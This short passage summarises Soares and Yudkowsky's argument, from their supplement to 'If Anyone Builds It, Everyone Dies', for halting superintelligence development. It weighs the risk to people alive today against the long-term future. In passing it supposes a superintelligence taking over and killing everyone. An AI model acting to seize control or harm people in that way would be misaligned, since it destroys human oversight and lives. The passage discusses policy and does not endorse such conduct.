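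Soares and Yudkowsky say in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they care about both existing people and the long-term future, and see no fundamental conflict between them. They think the best way to protect both is to stop work on superintelligence for the foreseeable future. That follows if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If people had a good chance of surviving a takeover and receiving the new medicine, a long halt could still be best for the distant future, but many people alive today could die waiting for that medicine.
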